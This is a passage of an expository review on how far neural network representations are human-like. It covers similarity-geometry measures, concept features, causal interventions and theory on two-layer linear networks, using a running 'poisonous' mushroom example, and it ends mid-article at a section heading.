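# Levels of human-likeness in neural network representations: shared geometry, shared concepts and shared causal roles

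## The three claims and the terms needed to compare them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long intermediate lists of numbers, called its internal representations. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have long compared these representations with human minds and brains, and some have concluded that a network represents the world in a human-like way. This conclusion can mean three things. The first is *shared geometry*, which means that items people judge similar also lie close together in the network's representations. The second is *shared concepts*, which means that parts of the representations correspond to concepts people have names for. The third is *shared causal roles*, which means that the network uses a concept, and draws inferences from it, as people do.

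It is easy to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. A correlation between neural activity and some property of a stimulus does not by itself show that later brain regions use the information, but readers often assume that they do, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review of what different fields mean by "representation".

Human-like also differs from human-level. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that a program can match human accuracy in mathematics by methods no person would use. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that runs them. A machine can resemble people in one of these respects but not the other two. Shared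 geometry, shared concepts and shared causal roles all concern representations and processes, so good answers are not enough to establish any of them.

### Layers, activations and interventions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the products and then applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation* for that input. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so researchers can describe two activations as near or far apart.

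A *direction* in this space gives the weights for a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length one, the weighted sum v·h is found by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2), v·h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A *feature* is a direction, or a single unit (one position in the list), that researchers treat as representing one thing. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. The simplest kind compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

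A probe only observes. An *intervention* changes the activation while the network is running and lets the later layers carry on from the altered numbers. Three kinds recur in this field:

- *Ablation* removes a feature. The new activation is h − (v·h)v, which in the example is (−0.32, 0.24) and contains nothing of v.
- *Steering* adds the feature's direction. The new activation is h + αv, where the researcher picks the strength α.
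- An *interchange intervention* copies part of the activation from another input. If the second input produces h′, the new activation is h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, so the amount of v comes from the second input and everything else from the original one.

The evidence in each case is what happens to the output.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

*Representational alignment* is agreement between the internal representations of two systems, which may be two people, a person and a network, or two networks. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists half a dozen other names for the idea. Some of them, such as "conceptual alignment" and "model alignment", are easily confused with *AI alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Two systems can have similar representations and different goals, just as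 a poisoner and a toxicologist may agree closely about which plants are poisonous but plan to use them differently.

The relation between representational and behavioral alignment is an empirical question. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that more representational alignment does not always bring better performance or better-aligned behavior. They cite Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found that models learned new tasks from few examples when their representations agreed either closely or very badly with human ones, while models in between did worst.

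A network may behave well under test for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, so AI alignment researchers want to read from its activations what it represents and aims at, and to change it where it is wrong. Concepts that people have names for are the obvious ones to look for and change. A developer might monitor a cooking assistant for a feature that stands for "poisonous", or any assistant for one that stands for deceiving the user, and might strengthen or remove the feature. Monitoring works only if the feature tracks what it is supposed to stand for, and changing the feature works only if later layers use it. People can foresee the side effects of a change only if the network uses the concept roughly as they would. Ying and colleagues add that, in everyday use, people can predict a machine more easily, and so work with it better, when it reasons in patterns they know.

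### The three claims, for the concept "poisonous"

To test for shared geometry, a researcher compares two tables covering the same set of items. One lists how similar people judge each pair of items to be, and the other lists how close together the network's activations for each pair are. Correlating the two tables is the core of representational similarity analysis (RSA). If people place toadstools near deadly berries and far from blueberries, and the activations show the same arrangement, the geometry matches on those items. People's judgments depend on the question they are asked. If asked only about appearance, they would place toadstools near button mushrooms.

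The idea goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 proposed looking for a *second-order isomorphism*, a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. Unlike the older view that an inner representation resembles its object, theirs doesn't require the representation of a square to be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a persimmon's taste. Researchers can therefore compare a brain with a computer program using only a table of similarities for each. But because the tables contain only similarities, the label "poisonous" appears in neither. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity methods leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

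The shared concepts claim is that some feature in the network matches a human label. For the label "poisonous", that feature would be active on poisonous things and on little else. A feature that is active on every mushroom doesn't match, because it is also active on edible ones, and a feature that is active only on death caps doesn't match, because it is inactive on other poisons such as arsenic. Researchers find candidate features with probes, or with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

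*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces the philosophical tradition behind this claim to Fred Dretske and others. In that tradition, a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. But this condition is easy to meet. The signals leaving the retina already contain what a person needs to recognize an object, yet, as Baker and colleagues explain, a simple linear decoder cannot extract the object's identity from them. Later stages of the visual system put the information into a usable format. Similarly, a photograph of a death cap carries much of what an expert needs to identify the mushroom, but we wouldn't say the image file has the concept "poisonous". The claim about a network is therefore partly about format, since it requires the information to be available in something as simple as one feature. What counts as simple depends on who or what is reading the information.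 For example, an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key.

The claim of shared causal roles concerns what the feature does once it is active. For "poisonous", the claim has at least three parts. The feature leads the model to advise against eating the thing. It stops having this effect when the input makes clear that the thing is only a picture. It also combines with information about dose, so the model gives different answers for a trace and a cupful.

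This claim descends from *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a representation gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's perception, thought and decisions. The philosopher Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes conceptual role as the causal role of an expression in reasoning and deliberation. His example is an inner symbol that links "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if … then" provided that it interacts in the right way with other thoughts:

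- The thought that Felix is a cat tends to produce the thought that he is an animal.
- The thought that he is not an animal tends to block "Felix is a cat" and to produce its denial.
- The question whether he is an animal tends to start a search for whether he is a cat.

A representation's conceptual role excludes its effects outside reasoning. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which leaves out whatever herring may do to amuse penguins. Similarly, if a "poisonous" feature makes the word "skull" slightly more likely, that effect need not be part of the feature's conceptual role.

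In the encyclopedia entry *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) includes in a thought's conceptual role both the effects it has and the effects it would have had if other things had been different. Researchers can produce such counterfactual cases in a network by intervening on it, whereas with a brain they mostly have to guess. The version of the theory that Block favors adds a second factor, the connection between a representation and the things it refers to, because two thinkers could reason identically with a word and still refer to different substances. A network can fail on either factor. Its "poisonous" feature could have all the right effects but be active on the wrong mushrooms, or it could be active on the right mushrooms but have none of those effects.

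### Used, and used as people use it

The causal-role claim is that the network uses the concept and uses it as people do. These two parts need different evidence.

A brain or network can contain information that researchers can easily read but that it doesn't use. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle give an example in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. Experimenters can tell from the activity of face-selective areas in the brain whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. If the brain doesn't depend on that activity to recognize houses and chairs, the areas encode those objects without representing them in the fuller, capital-letter sense. Ablation is the natural way to check whether a network uses a feature. If removing the "poisonous" feature eliminates warnings about death caps but leaves other answers unchanged, there is good reason to think the network was using it.

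That result would leave the second claim open. Suppose that the feature adds a warning to the answer whenever it is active. Ablation removes the warning, and steering produces one about bread, so the network plainly uses the concept. But the same network warns against licking a painting of a toadstool as if it were a real toadstool, and it gives the same reply about one apple seed as about a cupful. Animal research has a real example of this gap. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the strike at prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, researchers still debate what exactly the activity represents.

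Testing for use requires only the network's outputs before and after an intervention. Testing for human-like use also requires a model of human reasoning specific enough to predict which answers should change and which should not, and someone has to decide which inferences that model includes. Block raised this problem about people, asking whether two people share a concept if only one of them infers "dangerous" from "tiger", or if they disagree about "animal". He saw no principled line between inferences that belong to the meaning and inferences that reflect what a person knows, and suggested replacing "same or different meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. A network's match with human use should likewise be measured by degree, on a stated list of inferences. The theory does not specify that list. Block's encyclopedia entry calls it more a framework than a theory and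 says its supporters disagree about which inferences count and whether widespread errors are among them.

Errors matter a good deal for "poisonous". Toxicologists hold that the dose makes the poison. In the early 1990s, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic put the same questions to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, for *Intuitive Toxicology*, and found the public much less sensitive to dose. Laypeople tended to regard a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and to equate even a small exposure to a toxic one with almost certain harm, though they did consider dose for prescription drugs. *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, a recent paper on chemical warning labels, describes public intuition similarly. So a network that ignores dose may be closer to the average person than one whose "poisonous" feature combines smoothly with dose, as a toxicologist's reasoning does.

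The picture test has a similar complication. *Head versus heart* describes experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which participants watched sugar being poured from a commercial package into two clean bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Most were afterwards more reluctant to drink sugar water from the bottle labelled cyanide. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports that even a label denying the danger, such as "not poison", put some people off. Presumably few of them would have told a friend that the sugar was deadly. Better knowledge therefore overrides the idea "poisonous" in what people believe, but only partly in what they are willing to swallow, and a reference model has to specify which of the two it describes.

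A description of what people infer from a word like "poisonous" also has to come from data. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them on social and moral judgment, and the answers matched the benchmarks' official labels only 69.7% of the time on average. A researcher who relies on intuition to describe people's inferences can expect to be wrong fairly often.

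### No claim implies another

None of the three claims implies another without further assumptions. Baker and colleagues class both RSA and linear probes as tests of whether information is in a usable format. Showing that a network uses the information requires evidence of downstream effects, most directly from interventions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed two-layer linear networks mathematically and found that even these simple networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations.

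The assumptions that would close the gap are sometimes reasonable. Braun and colleagues also found that networks whose output withstands random noise in their weights have much less freedom and must adopt task-specific representations. Whether representational similarity guarantees functional similarity also depends on the definitions of the two terms. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that it does, for every task whose answer is determined by the input, if representational similarity means that the representations preserve the whole input. That condition is far stronger than a correlation between two tables of similarities. Functional similarity in this sense requires only that the representations preserve the information needed for the task, whether or not the network uses it.

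## Shared geometry: comparing a network's similarities with human judgments

Comparing people's table of similarities with a network's takes only a short calculation. It is harder to decide, before running it, how to collect the human table and which differences between the tables should count.

### From human judgments to a table of similarities

The most direct way to collect human similarity judgments is to show people two items at a time and ask how similar they are, say from 1 to 9. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 360 pictures make 64,620 pairs. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. In multi-arrangement tasks, participants instead move images around a screen until the distances between them reflect their similarity, which covers many pairs at once.

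In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three items and picks the one that differs most from the other two, without giving any numerical ratings. The remaining two are treated as the most similar pair. The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object with ordinary English names. Martin Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people online. That covers less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each pair of objects appears in about eight of the choices on average. An algorithm then gives each object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until objects that people tend to leave together have similar lists. Comparing the finished lists gives a similarity for every pair of objects.

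No network can match every human choice, because people disagree. The odd one out is obvious among cat, dog and candelabra, but not among knife, table and candelabra. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from the disagreement among them that the best achievable accuracy is 67.22%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses 67.22% as the ceiling for networks.

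### Four scores and what they ignore

For the correlation in RSA, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the dissimilarity of each pair with its rank. With n pairs and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four items make six pairs:

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank in the network | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 | 1 |
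| car–truck | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| wolf–car | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| wolf–truck | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Much of that score comes from two of the items being animals and the other two being vehicles. A network that put dog–wolf and car–truck in the first two places, but ordered the pairs within those places and the remaining places at random, would score 0.69 on average. If it reversed the human order within both groups, it would still score 0.37. A fairly high correlation can therefore reflect mostly agreement about broad categories.

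Three other scores are common:

- *Centered kernel alignment (CKA)* first subtracts the average activation from every activation, then computes the product h_i·h_j of the activations for every pair of items i and j. If K_ij and L_ij are these products in the two systems, CKA = ΣK_ij L_ij / √(ΣK_ij² × ΣL_ij²). It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.
- *Procrustes analysis* shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other. A common score is R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points) / (squared distances of the human points from their average).
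- *Odd-one-out accuracy* finds the most similar pair in each triplet from the activations and takes the remaining item as the network's choice. The score is the share of triplets in which this is also the human choice.

All four measures are unaffected by rotating the whole space or scaling it uniformly, so a network can get a perfect score even if none of its individual units stands for anything a person would recognize. Shifting all the points together doesn't affect CKA or Procrustes analysis, nor does it affect RSA or odd-one-out accuracy if they use straight-line distances. If they use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two activations, a shift can change the result, but the length of each activation has no effect. Rank-based RSA and odd-one-out accuracy are also unaffected by any distortion that keeps the similarities in the same order, but Shi, Han and colleagues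 (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such a distortion can lower CKA.

Stretching a representation in one direction can change any of the scores. Suppose that people's similarities for the four items depend on two properties, kind and size, which place the items at dog (2, 1), wolf (2, −1), car (−2, 1) and truck (−2, −1). A network that has the same two properties but gives size three times the weight would place them at dog (2, 3), wolf (2, −3), car (−2, 3) and truck (−2, −3). The dog is now nearer to the car than to the wolf.

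| Score | Network is a rotated copy | Network has size tripled |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances) | 1 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.62 |
| Procrustes R² | 1 | 0.75 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The four numbers in the last column describe the same mismatch, so a 0.75 on one measure does not indicate a closer match than a 0.62 on another. How bad the mismatch is remains debatable, because the network has all the information that people use, arranged along the same two dimensions, and differs only in how much weight one of them has.

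### Vision networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested vision networks in 2022 and found that, without any fitting, accuracy at naming the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, barely correlated with accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS (r = 0.099). Architecture also made little difference, as networks of different designs trained toward the same objective matched people about equally well. Changing the objective within one standard design changed the match substantially. Training on larger and more varied data improved the match, as did training on images with text. The match also depended on the concept that set the odd one out apart. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' activations, but those related to royalty and sports were not.

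Three years later, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, traced much of the shortfall to broad distinctions between kinds of thing. Their new set of human odd-one-out choices, called Levels, separates broad distinctions (three quite different kinds of thing) from fine ones (three things of the same kind) and from category boundaries (two of one kind and one of another). Ordinary image classifiers handled category boundaries well. On broad distinctions, existing networks matched the majority human choice between 36.1% and 57.4% of the time, and the lowest figure is hardly better than guessing. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

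They then trained networks to remove the shortfall:

1. They took one large vision network as a teacher and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to the THINGS choices, including an estimate of how unsure people were about each triplet.
2. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's transformed activations and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
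3. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer to each triplet.
4. They trained a range of existing networks to reproduce those probabilities.

On broad distinctions, the retrained networks matched the majority human answer between 65.7% and 68.6% of the time. This is above the 61.9% rate at which people agreed with one another, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. On fine distinctions, the gains were smaller and the networks ended up just below the human figure of 65.9%. The networks' uncertainty on broad distinctions also correlated more strongly with the time people took to answer, at about 0.5 compared with less than 0.2 before retraining.

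The retraining also improved later performance. In one-shot classification, where a system sees a single labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also rose on all four tests in which the new images came from different subgroups than the training images, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. These gains are good reasons to want human-like geometry in a vision system, but it is unclear whether they come from matching people as such. Human judgments are a convenient source for a sound sorting of images into animals, plants and vehicles, but such a sorting might help with new examples wherever it came from. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that a perfect match is always desirable, since human judgments contain contradictions and mistakes.

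### Language models: activations and answers

Researchers can compute similarities from a language model's activations or ask the model which things are alike. The two methods can give very different results. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared them in small and mid-sized models. Its human data came from 1,322 people who saw an anchor word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. On the 2,539 word triplets analyzed, the average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

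When models were scored on the activations in their best layer, several of the 32 reached the same 82%, including one with only 450 million parameters (adjustable weights), and size made no consistent difference. Size mattered a great deal when they were scored on their answers. After instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest Qwen-2.5 model scored 80% from its activations but 44% from its answers, which is worse than chance. The version with seven billion parameters scored 79% both ways. A small model can evidently have a human-like arrangement of words in its activations but fail to use it when answering.

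Activations can also fail to reflect similarities that people find obvious. When people were offered *rat* and *meow* as partners for *cat*, most chose *meow*, but the activations of every model without instruction tuning put *rat* closer. The distances between a model's activations only weakly predicted which word triplets people disagreed on.

This gap matters for *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, in which Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) use only models' answers to study what makes some models more human-like than others. Each of 77 open models answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, drawn from 128 of the THINGS objects. An algorithm turned the answers into a list of 30 numbers per object, and Procrustes analysis compared these lists with the human ones. Using answers is sensible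 because nobody knows which layers to compare across different families of model, and because people and models take nearly the same test. But the resulting score measures the similarities in a model's answers, which may differ from those in its activations.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a match with people, and models with wider layers also matched people better. The paper's abstract also lists larger attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) as a predictor, but their size had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the models' other properties. Models with more parameters matched people better (r = 0.45), but parameter count added nothing once the analysis included those other properties.

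Linhardt and colleagues found an effect of size in answers but not in activations, so part of what Studdiford and colleagues measured is probably the ability to answer the question at all. That ability can't fully explain the effect of instruction tuning, which also raised the score from activations in the Qwen-2.5 models, from about 66% to 79%.

A high score also doesn't require much intelligence. Several open models matched human judgments better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, though they scored far lower on a demanding reasoning test. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and cannot answer questions, also did well.

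### Which dimensions match

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked for the specific properties that a network and people share, which a single score for a whole table does not show. Models that take both images and text rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs, drawn from 30 geological categories, on a scale from 1 to 9. An algorithm then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that similar ones lay close together, and Procrustes analysis rotated this space onto the human one. Their version of the analysis may also rescale each dimension separately, so it would not penalize the network that gives size triple weight.

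For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. The red-green correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed the model's space ten dimensions before rotating it onto the human eight, so the color information was present. An ordinary image classifier, compared using its activations, had a correlation of 0.01 for red and green.

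They also tested whether the spaces could predict how people categorize. A standard psychological model predicts how people will classify an item from its distance to examples they have seen. Given distances from the human similarity ratings, the model explained 83.5% of the variance in how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. Given distances from GPT-4o's ratings, it explained 89.5%. This is probably because the human ratings were noisy. Most pairs had only one or two, and GPT-4o's ratings may be a cleaner estimate of what people would say on average. Adding five more rated properties narrowed the gap, with 92.1% explained against 92.8%.

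Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best average correlation with the human dimensions, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, yet its space explained only 75.7% of the variance in categorization. This should worry anyone who ranks models by geometry. Sanders and colleagues treat the models as a cheap substitute for human ratings, and the results support that use, at least for rocks. They do not present the match as evidence of a shared mechanism.

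### Fitting the network to people

A researcher who thinks that the network with triple-weighted size is human-like in the way that matters can fit the weights before scoring. The usual method multiplies every activation by a matrix W, computes similarities from the results, and adjusts W until the similarities predict human choices. If S_bc is the fitted similarity of items b and c, the predicted probability that a person picks a as the odd one out is

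p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)),

where T sets how random the choices are. In the example, a W that leaves kind alone and divides size by three makes every score perfect. There is a respectable case for allowing this, since people and networks may share dimensions and weight them differently. A fitted W can also capture something general about people. The transformations that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to THINGS in 2022 improved agreement with two other sets of human judgments, on different images and from a different task.

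W is so flexible that quite different networks can fit the same people's judgments equally well. For a layer of 1,000 units, it has a million adjustable weights. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) found this problem with twenty vision networks. After fitting, several networks predicted human choices almost as well as the ceiling allows, and no single one was significantly better than the rest.

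To test whether the best-fitting network is the right one, they needed a case where the right answer was known. They fitted all twenty networks to 4.5 million THINGS choices and set T so that each was as inconsistent as people are. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices in place of the human ones, and discarded its fitted weights. Next, they fitted all twenty networks, including the generator, to the artificial choices from scratch. If the method works, the generator should predict new choices about new images better than the other networks do. They repeated this with each network as the generator and 30 random samples of triplets for each generator, giving 600 trials per dataset size.

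With a few thousand triplets, the network that generated the data was the best match less than 20% of the time, where chance is 5%. The rate stayed below 50% with 100,000 triplets, more than many experiments collect, and below 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly the best match for data that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help, and with thirty candidates instead of twenty, the recovery rate leveled off near 70%. Even the easier task of identifying the generator's type of training (with labels, without labels, or with text) succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

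Networks were hardest to recover when fitting had changed their geometry a lot, because the more W rearranges a network's similarities, the less the result reflects the original network. Restricting W made it easier to identify the network that generated the data but worsened predictions of real human choices, so no setting was best for both. Real studies are in a worse position than these simulations, because the human mind that generated the data is never among the candidates.

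A high score after fitting supports a weaker claim, that a linear readout can recover human-like similarities from the activations. A probe gives similar evidence. A high fitted score doesn't support ranking networks by how human-like they are, and a study that reports only fitted scores omits the score before fitting, which readers most need.

The choice of layer raises a milder version of the same problem. Linhardt and colleagues report the best layer of each model, and its position varies between model families. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* describes similar variation in vision. The convolutional networks tested (an older design that scans an image with small filters) all matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images paired with text did so in their middle layers. Picking the best layer after seeing the human data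 gives each network several chances at a good score, and more chances to networks with more layers.

### Asymmetry and context

All these methods assume that similarity behaves like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected that assumption in 1977, citing evidence that human similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so if people judge a coyote to be more similar to a wolf than a wolf is to a coyote, no arrangement of points can reproduce both judgments. A single fixed arrangement also cannot fit judgments that change with context.

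The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can account for the effects of context if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. The network that triples the weight of size may therefore arrange dogs and cars as people would in a setting where size matters most. In the odd-one-out task, the third item provides some context because it affects which property stands out, but a table built from many triplets averages over these contexts.

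*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) builds Nosofsky's idea into neural networks. The data came from people who saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each response into triplets, with the central image as context. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. When the context was a deer, people rejected the canoe instead, leaving two images containing animals.

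In their model, the similarity of images i and j in context c is s = x_iᵀ A_c x_j, where x_i and x_j are the transformed activations for the two images and A_c is a matrix computed from the context image. A_c strengthens some directions and weakens others, so using the deer as context can give more weight to whatever the dog and the cart-horse have in common. Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a model fitted the same way without it, and it helped even in networks already put through the 2025 retraining toward human similarities.

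This answers half of Tversky's objection. A_c is symmetric, so the similarity of i to j still equals that of j to i, and Born and colleagues leave asymmetric comparisons to future work. Their method can also reweight any direction in the space, whereas people seem to shift attention only between certain fixed dimensions. A matrix that changes with every context is more flexible than a single W, so a good fit is presumably weaker evidence of a shared representation.

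### Agreement between networks

The studies above compare networks with people, whereas the *Platonic representation hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) concerns how networks compare with each other. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If networks converged on human representations, they would also converge on each other, because two networks that both match people closely must be similar. But networks can resemble each other without resembling people. The language models that put *cat* nearer to *rat* than to *meow* agree with one another and not with people. The convergence between networks also looks weaker in larger collections of data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 images with captions and found each item's ten nearest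 neighbors, once in a vision network and once in a language model. The two sets of neighbors overlapped by 13.5%. When the neighbors could come from 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8%, while the overlap between networks of the same type fell far less. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbors grew to one percent of the collection. Both networks group cars with cars, but with enough pictures, the vision network's nearest neighbor is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is the same model of car.

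Researchers dispute how much global agreement remains. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence on measures such as CKA largely disappeared, though networks still shared neighbors. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers. They also attribute the fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues report at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbors among millions of items lie much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand and so test finer distinctions. The choice of score also matters. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision networks with language models, agreement reached 83–92% of the level between two vision networks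 by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad differences between items, but only 51–58% by RSA, which reflects the full ordering of similarities. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring from agreement among networks that they all represent a single underlying reality. It argues that without an account of what makes a representation stand for one thing and not another, supporters of the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

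## Why matching geometry does not settle what a network computes

Three items and two hidden units are enough to show how geometry and function can come apart in both directions.

### The gap in a small network

Suppose a network receives two numbers for each food and must output the same two numbers. The first is 1 if the food is poisonous and −1 if it is harmless. The second is 1 if the food is red and −1 if it is not. A fly agaric, a red and poisonous mushroom, is A = (1, 1). A death cap is poisonous but pale green, so it is B = (1, −1), and a strawberry is C = (−1, 1). The network multiplies its input by a matrix of hidden weights to get an activation, then multiplies the activation by another matrix, the *readout*, to get its output.

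One solution copies the numbers at both steps. Another multiplies poisonousness by 10 and redness by 0.1 in the hidden layer, and the readout undoes this by multiplying them by 0.1 and 10. The outputs are the same for every possible input, but the distances are not:

| | Copying network | Stretching network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for A (fly agaric) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Activation for B (death cap) | (1, −1) | (10, −0.1) |
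| Activation for C (strawberry) | (−1, 1) | (−10, 0.1) |
| Distance A–B | 2 | 0.2 |
| Distance A–C | 2 | 20 |

If people think a fly agaric is much more like a death cap than like a strawberry, only the stretching network matches their judgment, even though the two networks' answers are indistinguishable.

In the reverse case, two networks both have the copying network's hidden layer but differ in their readouts. One readout passes on only the first number, so it groups the fly agaric with the death cap and could serve as a poison warning. The other passes on only the second number, so it groups the fly agaric with the strawberry and would be useless as a poison warning, because it would warn people about anything red. Every similarity score between the networks' hidden activations is perfect because those activations are identical. The scores don't take the readouts into account, although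 they are the only difference between the networks.

### When the task does fix the geometry

The stretching network is one of infinitely many alternatives. Multiplying the hidden weights by any invertible matrix Q, and the readout by its inverse, leaves the outputs unchanged. Braun and colleagues described the complete set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can fit its training data as well as possible, and picked out four families:

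- *General solutions* only have to fit the data.
- *Least-squares solutions* also keep the overall function from input to output as small as possible, so they ignore any direction of input that never occurred in training.
- *Minimum representation-norm solutions* fit the data with the smallest activations and readout weights, measured by their sum of squares.
- *Minimum weight-norm solutions* do so with the smallest hidden and readout weights.

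General and least-squares solutions allow almost any table of similarities between activations. For example, the researchers found weights that solved a task about where items belong in a hierarchy while the plotted activations formed the shape of an elephant. In the two minimum-norm families, the training data determine the whole table, so the activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the family with the smallest activations and readout weights, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. In the family with the smallest weights, the similarities also reflected how alike the inputs were. A network from one family therefore matches a network from the other imperfectly, even when both compute the same function.

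Whether a need for robustness pushes networks toward the fixed geometries depends on where the noise is. Noise in the input affects the copying and stretching networks equally because both compute the same function, but noise in the weights affects the stretching network more. The network multiplies an error in a readout weight by the activation it is applied to, and an error in a hidden weight by the readout weights that follow it. The stretching network has a 10 in both places. If all weights receive small random errors of the same size, its expected squared output error is about 50 times that of the copying network.

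Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to weight noise are exactly those with minimum representation norm, and that the task determines their geometry. In the mushroom example, the most robust solution puts the death cap and the strawberry equally far from the fly agaric, and the copying network's error is within two percent of the minimum. Doing well on new data does not limit the geometry in this way.

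Connections in the brain are noisy, and many training methods favor small weights, so brains and networks may both tend toward the geometry that suits their task. Where that is so, a match between them is evidence that their tasks are alike. But Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle, and they warn against assuming it without a specific justification. In their simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which families they belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. The geometry of nonlinear networks can also vary without changing their answers. In one trained to read handwritten digits, the researchers rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

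Ordinary training may also favor some geometries without anyone adding noise. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They modeled its randomness as a slight preference for solutions with small gradients, meaning that no single example would change the weights much. Almost all the weights that fit the data perfectly give networks with different geometries, but those that also satisfy this preference give every layer of every network the same geometry, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in depth and width. The proof requires that the networks' remaining errors be noise unrelated to the input, so it does not apply when the right answer is too complicated for the network to fit.

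### Strong features hide weak ones

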